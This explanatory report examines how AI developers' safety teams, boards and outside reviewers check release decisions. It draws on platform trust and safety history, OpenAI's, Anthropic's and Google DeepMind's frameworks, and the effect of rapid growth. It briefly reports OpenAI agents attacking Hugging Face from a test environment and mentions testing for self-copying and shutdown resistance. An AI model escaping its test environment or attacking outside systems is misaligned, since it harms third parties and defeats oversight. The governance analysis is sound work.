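# Checks on AI companies' safety work: internal teams, boards, outside auditors and the effect of rapid growth

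## What safety teams do, and what makes a check independent

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models employ safety teams to find dangers in the companies' own products. These teams study how models behave, test what a new model could help someone do, build barriers against misuse and sometimes argue for delaying a release. Each company pays its safety team, decides what the team sees and can overrule it. Boards of directors, internal auditors, outside testers and regulators can provide further checks, but they all rely on the company for at least some of their information.

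Online platforms have faced the same difficulty for longer than AI companies. Since around 2000, marketplaces and social networks have run trust and safety departments, which write rules on abuse and harmful content, enforce them and handle appeals. Some of these departments gained influence and later lost it. Trust and safety departments have the longest record of any safety function inside fast-growing technology companies.

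### The work of a trust and safety team

Much of the harm that trust and safety staff deal with comes from products that work as intended. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* (Cryst, Grossman and colleagues) gives the example of a messaging app that carries a threat against someone's family. The app is working as designed, so its engineers have no fault to repair. Somebody has to write a rule on threats, find the messages that break it and decide what happens to the sender.

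Different staff handle each step. In *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, a lecture at Stanford University, Stamos (2026) lists twelve teams involved in the work. Policy staff draft the rule. Engineers train software to detect likely violations and build the form users fill in to report a post. Operations staff run the review queue, train reviewers, write their protocol and check the quality of their decisions. Reviewers pass threats that look imminent to a smaller group that handles emergencies and police requests. Investigators look for the network of accounts behind a post.

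A reviewer can keep content, delete it, or choose a milder measure, such as a warning label or reduced visibility. These milder options are listed in *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, from the Trust and Safety Professional Association, the field's professional body. A user who thinks the decision is wrong can appeal to the platform.

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team, according to TSPA. Site owners and individual administrators removed what they judged harmful, and few sites had an appeals process. The auction site eBay, an early exception, announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999. In 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that aimed to spot fraud before money moved between buyer and seller, as Cryst and colleagues recount.

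Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, draws on company documents to argue that eBay's new Trust and Safety department reconciled two visions of the company. Pierre Omidyar wanted a community that governed itself, and Meg Whitman wanted a centrally regulated marketplace suited to a public multinational. By presenting central control as protection for users, eBay made Whitman's marketplace acceptable to people who believed in Omidyar's community, and other large platforms adopted the practice. On this account, the department served a commercial need from the start. This causes little friction at a marketplace, because fraud drives customers away. At a social network, the department more often hurts the business by blocking accounts, disabling advertisements and slowing down new features. Stamos notes that many executives therefore regard it as a "cost center".

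Laws also shaped trust and safety teams. The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, for instance, exempts hosting services from liability for illegal content if they remove it quickly once they know of it, so they have a reason to employ people to do this. TSPA traces many teams to such laws, and in some companies trust and safety remains closely tied to the legal department.

Social networks then multiplied the volume of material. According to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026), the largest had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors on the work by the mid-2010s. The field later gained its own conferences, a journal and a professional association with more than 2,000 members. Citron and Waldman think its character is now changing, as companies have dismissed many of these staff and the remaining work leans towards compliance paperwork. An article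 in Tech Policy Press disputes this diagnosis and blames the recent harms on companies' indifference to consequences. Better-drafted legal duties might help if paperwork has displaced judgement, but they will do less if executives do not care about the result.

Contractors have done much of the content review on the largest platforms. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has relied on tens of thousands of them, who work for vendors in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026). They apply rules they did not write, and because they work for another firm, they are badly placed to question those rules.

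Software is now taking over this layer. In March 2026 Meta announced a shift to AI review over several years, and by June AI did half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems misread nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages from its own tests, and an average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

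### Safety teams inside an AI developer

The term "safety team" covers several jobs at an AI developer. In *AI Safety Part I*, another of the Stanford lectures, Stamos (2026) separates alignment, security and misuse, and describes tests for dangerous capabilities as a step before release. The table compares these four kinds of work with their nearest equivalents at a platform.

| Kind of team | What it works on | Where the harm would come from | Nearest platform equivalent |
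|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Whether a model pursues the goals its designers intend | The model itself | None |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Whether a model could help make biological or chemical weapons, attack computer systems, copy itself or resist shutdown | A user, or the model itself | Attempts to abuse a new feature before launch |
| Misuse safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring of use, investigation of abuse | A user | Detection, review and investigation |
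| Security | Theft of the model, poisoned training data, attempts to manipulate its behaviour | An outside attacker | The company's security team |

Many developers link the test results to decisions through a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. According to Stamos's summary of OpenAI's framework, a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or at least $100 billion in economic damage.

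Among AI companies' safety teams, those that handle misuse are the most similar to platform teams. In *An Introduction to Trust and Safety*, Stamos (2026) shows students an OpenAI job advertisement that would suit a social network. The recruit will investigate abusive and fraudulent behaviour, respond to incidents as they happen and expand automated detection. The two kinds of team also make similar errors. Platforms take down satire and journalism by mistake, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have relaxed restrictions on weapons-related subjects after finding that the restrictions blocked legitimate use.

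AI safety and online trust and safety overlap, but the two fields developed somewhat separately. In *Why trust and safety discussions are key to AI safety*, a World Economic Forum article, Callegari observes that people who assemble training data may not know the established protocols for handling illegal content. She also cautions that some lessons from online platforms will not carry over to AI.

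Social media platforms police what their users do, but AI developers must also police what their own product does. Vykhrest (2025), who worked on digital safety at TikTok, writes in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that social media amplified what users made, whereas advanced AI systems "actively generate, decide and act". This difference affects even routine detection. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing each upload with a database of digital fingerprints, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file.

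Timing differs too. A platform team learns about much of the harm from user reports. An unreleased model has no public users, so testers have to anticipate dangers and look for them. The company's own staff may already be using the model on internal systems, where the company has to respond to unsafe actions by limiting what the model can reach, because banning an account would not help. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), the check before release is the last one with full effect, because the company cannot patch copies that other people hold.

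These differences change what a safety team needs from its employer. A platform makes millions of small decisions to remove posts, but the decision to hold back a model is rare and expensive, and senior executives will usually want to make it themselves. Platforms' experience is therefore a better guide to how a safety team fares inside a company than to how to test a model.

### The three lines model

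Banks and many other large companies use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. Operating teams are the first line and manage the risks of what they make. The second line gives them expert help and challenges how they manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which tests the work of the other two and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the model, which was called "three lines of defense" until the IIA (2020) revised it.

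*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes what each line could do at an AI company. A research lead acts in the first line by giving outsiders only controlled access to a new model, to reduce misuse. The second line includes a risk team that drafts the company's testing rules, counts incidents and challenges the research lead's assessment. In the third line, an internal auditor might hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, to look for risks everyone else missed. The auditor might also look for ways around a policy that requires researchers to assess the social impact of their work.

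A developer's safety teams are harder to assign to a line. Schuett puts lawyers who are responsible for ensuring compliance in the first line and those who only advise in the second. By the same reasoning, engineers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are in the first line because they produce the refusals, and someone else has to test whether the refusals work. Schuett adds that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advises companies against giving them the second line's duties.

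The model is a useful way to ask who is checking whom, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, 75% said that their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and the studies he did find cover only internal audit. In one, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but the sample was small and perceptions are a weak measure of risk. Critics point out that second-line staff can adopt the outlook of the profit-seekers they work beside, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. In 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the model.

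### Safety culture

A company's formal structure doesn't determine what people do when a deadline is close and the rules are unclear. Nuclear engineers began using the term "safety culture" to discuss this problem after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* recounts that the operators had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state but had broken few vital operating rules, because nobody had set such rules out. Nobody had told the plant's management how hazardous this type of reactor became at low power, either.

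The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. In plainer terms, safety culture is the shared habits that determine what staff do about risk when rules, deadlines and rewards conflict. The IAEA has since widened its wording beyond nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general.

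The group held that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. It expected every organisation to respond, "But this is what we do already", so it looked for outward signs that others could examine. A company with a sound culture states that safety overrides production schedules when they conflict. It employs enough experienced people to do safety work without rushing, and if it is large, it has an independent internal unit that monitors safety practice and reports to senior management. These signs rest on expert judgement and were meant for self-examination, so they cannot prove that a culture is sound. But they suit AI developers, whose new models keep creating situations that no rule yet covers.

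### Five questions to ask of any check

The same five questions apply to any checker, whether it is a safety team, a board committee, an outside tester or a regulator.

1. Who appoints the checker, and who can remove them?
2. What can the checker see?
3. What can the checker stop?
4. Who pays the checker?
5. What may the checker publish?

The power to remove a reviewer usually matters more than the power to appoint one, because the threat of removal lasts as long as the job does. Internal audit has the clearest rule on this. According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained*, the 2020 version of the three lines model took out a vague layer of "senior management" between the auditors and the board, so that auditors could reach the directors without going through the managers they were examining.

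A check's independence depends partly on who chooses the material to be reviewed. If managers choose it, the checker can assess only what they decided to share. Access is especially difficult for outsiders. Schuett notes that they may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and that an external audit usually covers a single point in time.

Some safety teams can only advise against a decision, some can delay it until someone answers their objection, and some can veto it. Their power also depends on what is being decided. A trust and safety department may be able to remove any post but have no say over the launch of a feature, and a developer's safety team may control the filters on a public chatbot but not the training of its successor.

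Companies often pay for the checks on their own work, and this alone does not discredit a check. Facebook, for example, funded the Oversight Board, the independent body it set up in 2020 and to which it refers disputes over content. A check's independence depends on whether the company can cut the funding after an unwelcome finding. The nuclear advisers took a similar view of regulators, which they said need sufficient staff, funding and powers, and freedom from undue interference.

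People outside a company can act on a finding only if it is published. Cryst and colleagues observe that platform teams do a good deal of research into online harm but rarely publish it. Outside checkers often work under a contract that gives the company a redaction right, the power to remove confidential material before a report appears. What the report can reveal then depends largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

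A check's strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in another. An outside tester who is free to publish everything but sees only released products cannot warn anyone about a model that the company has so far used only internally. An employee may know all about that model but be fired for objecting to it.

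## Deciding whom a safety team answers to and what it can stop

A company that sets up a safety team has to decide whom the team answers to and what it can stop. The reporting line determines who sets the team's budget and who can replace its head. The team's formal power determines what happens when it objects. These choices are separate, so a team that reports directly to the chief executive may only be able to advise, while engineers may need approval from a team deep within a product group before they can launch.

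### Where the team sits

| The team reports to | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Early sight of designs, and engineers who can build the fixes | Its manager has launch and growth targets |
| Legal | Authority from laws that carry penalties | The work narrows to what the law requires |
| Public policy | Knowledge of how governments and campaigners will react | Its manager has to stay on good terms with those governments |
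| Research | Understanding of the model while it is still in training | Its colleagues build their careers on new capabilities |
| The chief executive | No manager in between who can bury a finding | It depends on one busy person, who also answers for revenue |

People who favour embedding safety staff in product or research teams argue that the staff learn more there. Vykhrest wants specialists "integrated into decision-making, not just consulted", throughout development, because fixing a finished product costs more and works less well. She points to early content moderation teams, which often ignored cultural context when building their systems and so removed too much in some cases and too little in others. Large platforms later brought regional specialists into mixed teams.

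The argument for a separate safety team is that it gives in to pressure less often. Someone who shares a deadline with the engineers she reviews will find it hard to tell them to miss it. But a separate team hears about problems later, and mostly from the people it is checking.

The two arguments apply to different jobs. Staff who build safeguards need to be close to the product, but staff who judge whether those safeguards are good enough need some distance from it. A company that gives both jobs to one team loses one of these advantages.

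Placing a safety team under a legal department changes which risks it examines. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. Its companion, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to this second framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the voluntary policy in 2025. So the law widened the scope, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no risk tiers for it. Citron and Waldman fear that a topic will enter the paperwork before anyone has worked out what to do about it, and this is a mild example. The EU's Digital Services Act also regulates the reporting line,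 by requiring very large platforms to have a compliance function independent of their operations.

### Advice, sign-off or veto

A safety team that can only advise leaves the decision with the executive who will answer for the consequences. It can also be frank about uncertain dangers, since a warning doesn't by itself stop a launch. But the executive can ignore its advice without anyone noticing, unless the rules require a written reply.

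A product that needs a reviewer's sign-off no longer launches by default if the reviewer does nothing. Senior managers can usually still overrule the reviewer, but they have to do it openly. The main danger is that reviewers will have too many launches to assess. A reviewer with forty launches to review in a month will approve most of them with little scrutiny, so the board can learn very little from the signature.

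If a safety team has a veto, nobody in management can overrule it. This gives the strongest protection against deadline pressure, and it makes sense where a mistake would be irreversible. Opponents argue that a team with no responsibility for revenue has little reason to accept any risk, and that needless delay does harm too, for example when a model would help defenders find security flaws. Product managers may also describe a launch as a test or a minor update to keep it outside the veto. Whoever appoints the veto holder can still choose someone unlikely to use it.

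### Facebook's content rules and its lobbyists

Facebook put the team that wrote its content rules under the executive who ran its government relations and lobbying. Monika Bickert, the head of content policy, reported to Joel Kaplan, the vice-president for global public policy. One reason to do this is that public-policy staff know local law and hear early when a rule is causing trouble. But Stamos, who was Facebook's chief security officer until 2018, argued in 2020 that having one organisation both set the platform's rules and keep governments happy was a core problem.

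Purnell and Horwitz (2020) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook's Hate-Speech Rules Collide With Indian Politics* that staff who policed the platform had concluded that Facebook should ban T. Raja Singh, a politician from India's governing party. Ankhi Das, the company's senior public-policy executive in India, opposed the ban. Facebook acknowledged that she had raised the political consequences but denied that her opposition was the only factor. It banned Singh about three weeks after the article appeared. One case can't establish how often lobbyists prevailed, but Facebook's statement confirms that a person responsible for relations with a government had a say in whether to punish a member of the governing party.

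### The civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political abuse, was part of the company's product side. It had its own engineers and data scientists, so it could build the measures it proposed. By 2020 it had roughly 200 people, according to Perrigo's *How Facebook Forced a Reckoning by Shutting Down the Team That Put People Ahead of Profits* (Time, 2021). In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up the team and moved its staff into a larger integrity organisation.

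Frances Haugen, a former member who later gave internal documents to US regulators, said the company had abandoned the work once the election was over. Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity, replied that Facebook had integrated the team into a larger one to use its methods on other problems too. The two accounts agree on most of the facts. The people and many of the tasks remained, but Facebook no longer had a unit leader whose main job was to raise objections about elections with senior management.

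OpenAI gave a similar answer in August 2026 about its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks. Constantin concludes that no single team has an overall view of them. Jain should have that view under the structure OpenAI describes, so it matters whether she has her own staff to combine the findings, for instance when a model's hacking skill could defeat the safeguards against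 its other dangers.

### Cross-check

Facebook also weakened enforcement without changing anyone's reporting line. Its cross-check programme was supposed to prevent mistaken removals of posts by prominent users. When a reviewer or software flagged a post from a listed account, the post stayed up until someone reviewed it further. *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that the programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020. A confidential company review in 2019 had called the favouritism "not publicly defensible".

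Some form of second review is reasonable. Meta made about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, so even a low error rate would produce many wrong removals, and wrongly removing a news organisation's report affects more people than removing a private joke. But in a December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board found that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. Most people who were going to see a post would have seen it by then. The board also found that Meta did not track whether the extra review made decisions more accurate, and that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. In one case, a famous footballer posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. Meta removed the post but let him keep his account, although the normal penalty was to disable it.

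The reviewers kept their formal powers and could still enforce every rule against ordinary users, but the company had made a list of people for whom enforcement worked differently. The organisation chart would not have shown this exception.

### One release decision at OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's decisions about releasing a model go through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from different parts of the company.

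1. Staff establish whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what its systems can do, even if only employees will use it, and significant changes to existing products. SAG settles doubtful cases.
2. Staff run automated tests, using a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that the results approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
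3. SAG reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a danger threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones.
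5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and according to OpenAI (2025) it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

These rules came under strain in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI assessed a model called Astra. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or plan and carry out attacks on them, with little or no human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations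 test the model.

The pause disrupted work at OpenAI. Eleven days later, Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems and the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Her role supports the case for embedding, because an executive with authority over research can stop it directly, but it also makes one person responsible for both progress and restraint.

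On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The company began releasing the model two days later.

The framework had not been ready for a Critical model. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards for that level, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached it. In mid-August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI can reply that Astra had no Critical designation in August, and that the September announcement sets out the safeguards required at that level. But the company was writing the standard in the same weeks as it was assessing the model the standard applied to, and a committee finds it harder to enforce a standard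 that is still open to negotiation.

### How much power the Safety Advisory Group has

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also act without SAG, and the framework explicitly states that the group cannot "filibuster". Under the framework, SAG should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

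The group became more important in 2025, when OpenAI placed all of its safety governance under the group. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group at the time, and that Candela, the head of Preparedness, had left that post to become an intern in a healthcare team. Rotating the chair brings in new views, but a chair who wants another term has to please the people whose launches she reviews.

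OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. With these protections, which a purely private adviser would lack, a fair number of people inside the company could find out if leadership overruled the group.

OpenAI has since added safety checks before release. The need for them became obvious in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from inside a test environment. A review before public release comes too late to catch problems at that stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that the company should require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety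 review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

The framework has SAG review every deployment it covers, but under the looser November wording, these determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG. The reason may be harmless, since the new stages probably involve many decisions too small for a senior committee. But an approval requirement works only if staff know whose approval they need, and the November wording leaves unclear when they need SAG's.

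A company also has to follow its own safety rules. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. No court has tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the state proves its case, a better-designed committee would not have been enough, because the company was not following the rules it already had.

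### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic promised in its first safety framework, in 2023, to appoint a responsible scaling officer and to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, kept the post. Under it, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model could go ahead, and they had to share their decision with the board before acting on it.

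This role is closer to a required sign-off than SAG's, because the officer takes part in the decision. From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He was hard to ignore and understood the models well, but he also helped lead the research that the policy could stop.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as letting more people veto big advances in capability than before, but with fewer rules requiring them to do so. He lists the veto holders as the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect part of the board. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so he considers it a plan that depends on trust.

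Anthropic also dropped part of the promise to pause. It would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under clauses like these, a safety team may have to show that a release would make the world more dangerous than it already is, which is much harder than showing that the model is dangerous.

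The later version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies heavily on periodic Risk Reports and provides for external reviewers. A periodic report informs people but doesn't by itself stop a model from being used. The review before employees start using a new model is the part that can block it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has a separate section on that review.

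### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind spreads the decision over several committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could be released generally only if a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework also named three councils that might review the response to a warning sign: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

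On paper this is a required approval, which is stronger than SAG's recommendation. A council is also harder to pressure than one person. But the framework joined the three names with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell in advance which body would decide. The members of such councils are also company executives. Anthropic's arrangement was clearer on this point, because everybody knew who was responsible for the decision.

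### A safety board shared by two companies

OpenAI and Microsoft tried using a joint Deployment Safety Board, which neither company controlled alone. Each company needed the board's approval to deploy models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4. This could have been a strong check, because some of the people reviewing each company's decisions did not work for that company's managers.

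Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo claimed that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it (Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance*, New York Times). Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small number of users had received results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

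The test was small and nobody has shown that it harmed a user, but it was serious because the rule depended on a company recognising its own test as a deployment. A joint board has no staff inside either company's engineering teams, so it learns of a launch only when somebody chooses to report it. The board had only an agreement, when it needed a technical lock, such as control over who can switch a model on for outside users.

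### When the testing period shrinks

A reviewer with full authority can still fail if the company leaves too little time. In July 2024, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski reported in the Washington Post (*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it "failed" its first test*) that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

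The following April, Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with the newer o3. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

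Four days after that report, OpenAI published its revised framework, which makes the same argument at more length. The company says models now improve without as much new training, so releases come more often and it needs tests that keep pace, with occasional deeper studies to check the automated results. This is a fair answer for dangers that automated tests measure well, but a weaker one for others. A laboratory study of whether a model helps a novice handle dangerous biological material, for example, can take weeks of bench work that software cannot speed up. If the launch date is already fixed, SAG has the option to ask for such a study but cannot realistically use it.

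A safety team's power depends partly on how much time it has to test. A company can protect that time by starting the testing period when testers receive the final model and letting the safety team, rather than the product manager, extend it.

### Signs that a gate has stopped working

Standing exemptions from review are the easiest warning sign to look for. Meta's cross-check program kept a list of exempt accounts, and an auditor could have asked how many there were, who could add one and when each exemption expired. AI developers tend to exempt categories of release instead. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that staff have fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. That is sensible for a small update, but if most of a company's releases qualified for the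 exemption, the full review would cover very few of them.

The label a company gives a release can also affect when it reports safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that reports a model's tests, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. People outside the company could already use the model, so the label did not change their exposure to any risks.

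A review that comes after a launch can document it but can't stop it. The Indian test of GPT-4 eventually got its approval, but by then the test had already happened and the board could only decide whether to object. Investigators can find such cases by comparing when the testers received the final version, when they delivered their report, when the executive decided and when the first outside user got access. They can also ask about any marketing booking or customer contract that predates the safety report.

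Overrides are harder to see from outside. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major release decisions, but its framework does not require it to reveal that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had recommended something else. The usual remedy is a register that lists each recommendation, the final decision and, where they differ, the executive's written reasons. A copy goes directly to the board.

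An empty register may mean that leadership followed every recommendation because each was sound, or that the reviewers learned to recommend only what leadership would accept. Interviews with the reviewers and early drafts of their reports would help show which explanation is right.

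## Keeping safety work staffed and followed as a company grows

A safety team can keep its reporting line and formal powers and still lose influence as the company grows. New staff arrive faster than anyone can teach them how the company handles risk. The number of launches grows faster than the number of reviewers, and pay favours people who ship products over those who delay them. When small exceptions have no bad consequences, staff start to treat them as normal.

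### How quickly newcomers outnumber veterans

If a company with 1,000 staff doubles in size every year while 10% of its people leave annually, after one year it has 2,000 employees, of whom 900 were there at the start and 1,100, or 55%, are new. After two years, about 20% of the staff are from the original 1,000. Their share shrinks to 45% of what it was each year, because 90% of them stay while the company doubles.

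Suppose the company also has a safety team of 50 that grows by 30% a year.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Original staff who remain | 1,000 | 900 | 810 | 729 |
| Original staff as a share | 100% | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Safety team | 50 | 65 | 85 | 110 |
| Safety team as a share | 5% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

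After two years, the company's managers can truthfully tell the board that the safety team has grown by about 70%, but the team would have needed 200 people to keep its original share of staff. If launches also double each year, the time available to review each one falls to 42% of what it was, for example from ten days to about four.

The safety team's share of headcount is a crude measure. Many new employees may sell subscriptions or run data centres and create no extra work for the safety team, and software can take over some of the testing. Newcomers may also bring better habits from aviation or medicine. A falling share is a reason to ask how much work each reviewer has, but it doesn't prove neglect.

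When rapid hiring dilutes a safety culture, the parts nobody has written down suffer most. An employee who remembers the company postponing a launch over an ambiguous test result may expect to be heard when she raises another one. A new hire doesn't have that memory, so he relies on the written rules and what he sees his manager praise.

Managers usually praise launches. It is harder to credit an engineer for a delay, because nobody can point to the accident it prevented. Employee shareholdings add to the pressure to launch by giving every employee, including the safety staff, a stake in growth. OpenAI's annual revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and the company was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. It had also just bought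 back nearly $7 billion of its shares. Such buybacks can make it easier for long-serving employees to leave, which makes their proportion of the staff fall faster.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) for the process by which a group comes to accept something its own standards had ruled out. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

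Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that a margin of safety remained and classed the risk as acceptable. The damage was worse on later flights, and each safe return made it easier to accept the next case. The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold weather forecast for the morning. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

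Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures. Each step had passed the proper reviews, but together the steps had changed the standard a great deal. An auditor who checked only for missing signatures would have found little wrong.

In February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up as it returned to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The design requirements did not allow for such strikes, but they had happened on many flights, and NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found the same pattern Vaughan had described, even though NASA had reorganised its safety work after Challenger. It also found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and that a fixed date for a space station launch had put pressure on managers. The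 board recommended making a separate engineering authority responsible for the technical requirements and for deciding on every waiver, so that a programme under schedule pressure could not grant its own exceptions.

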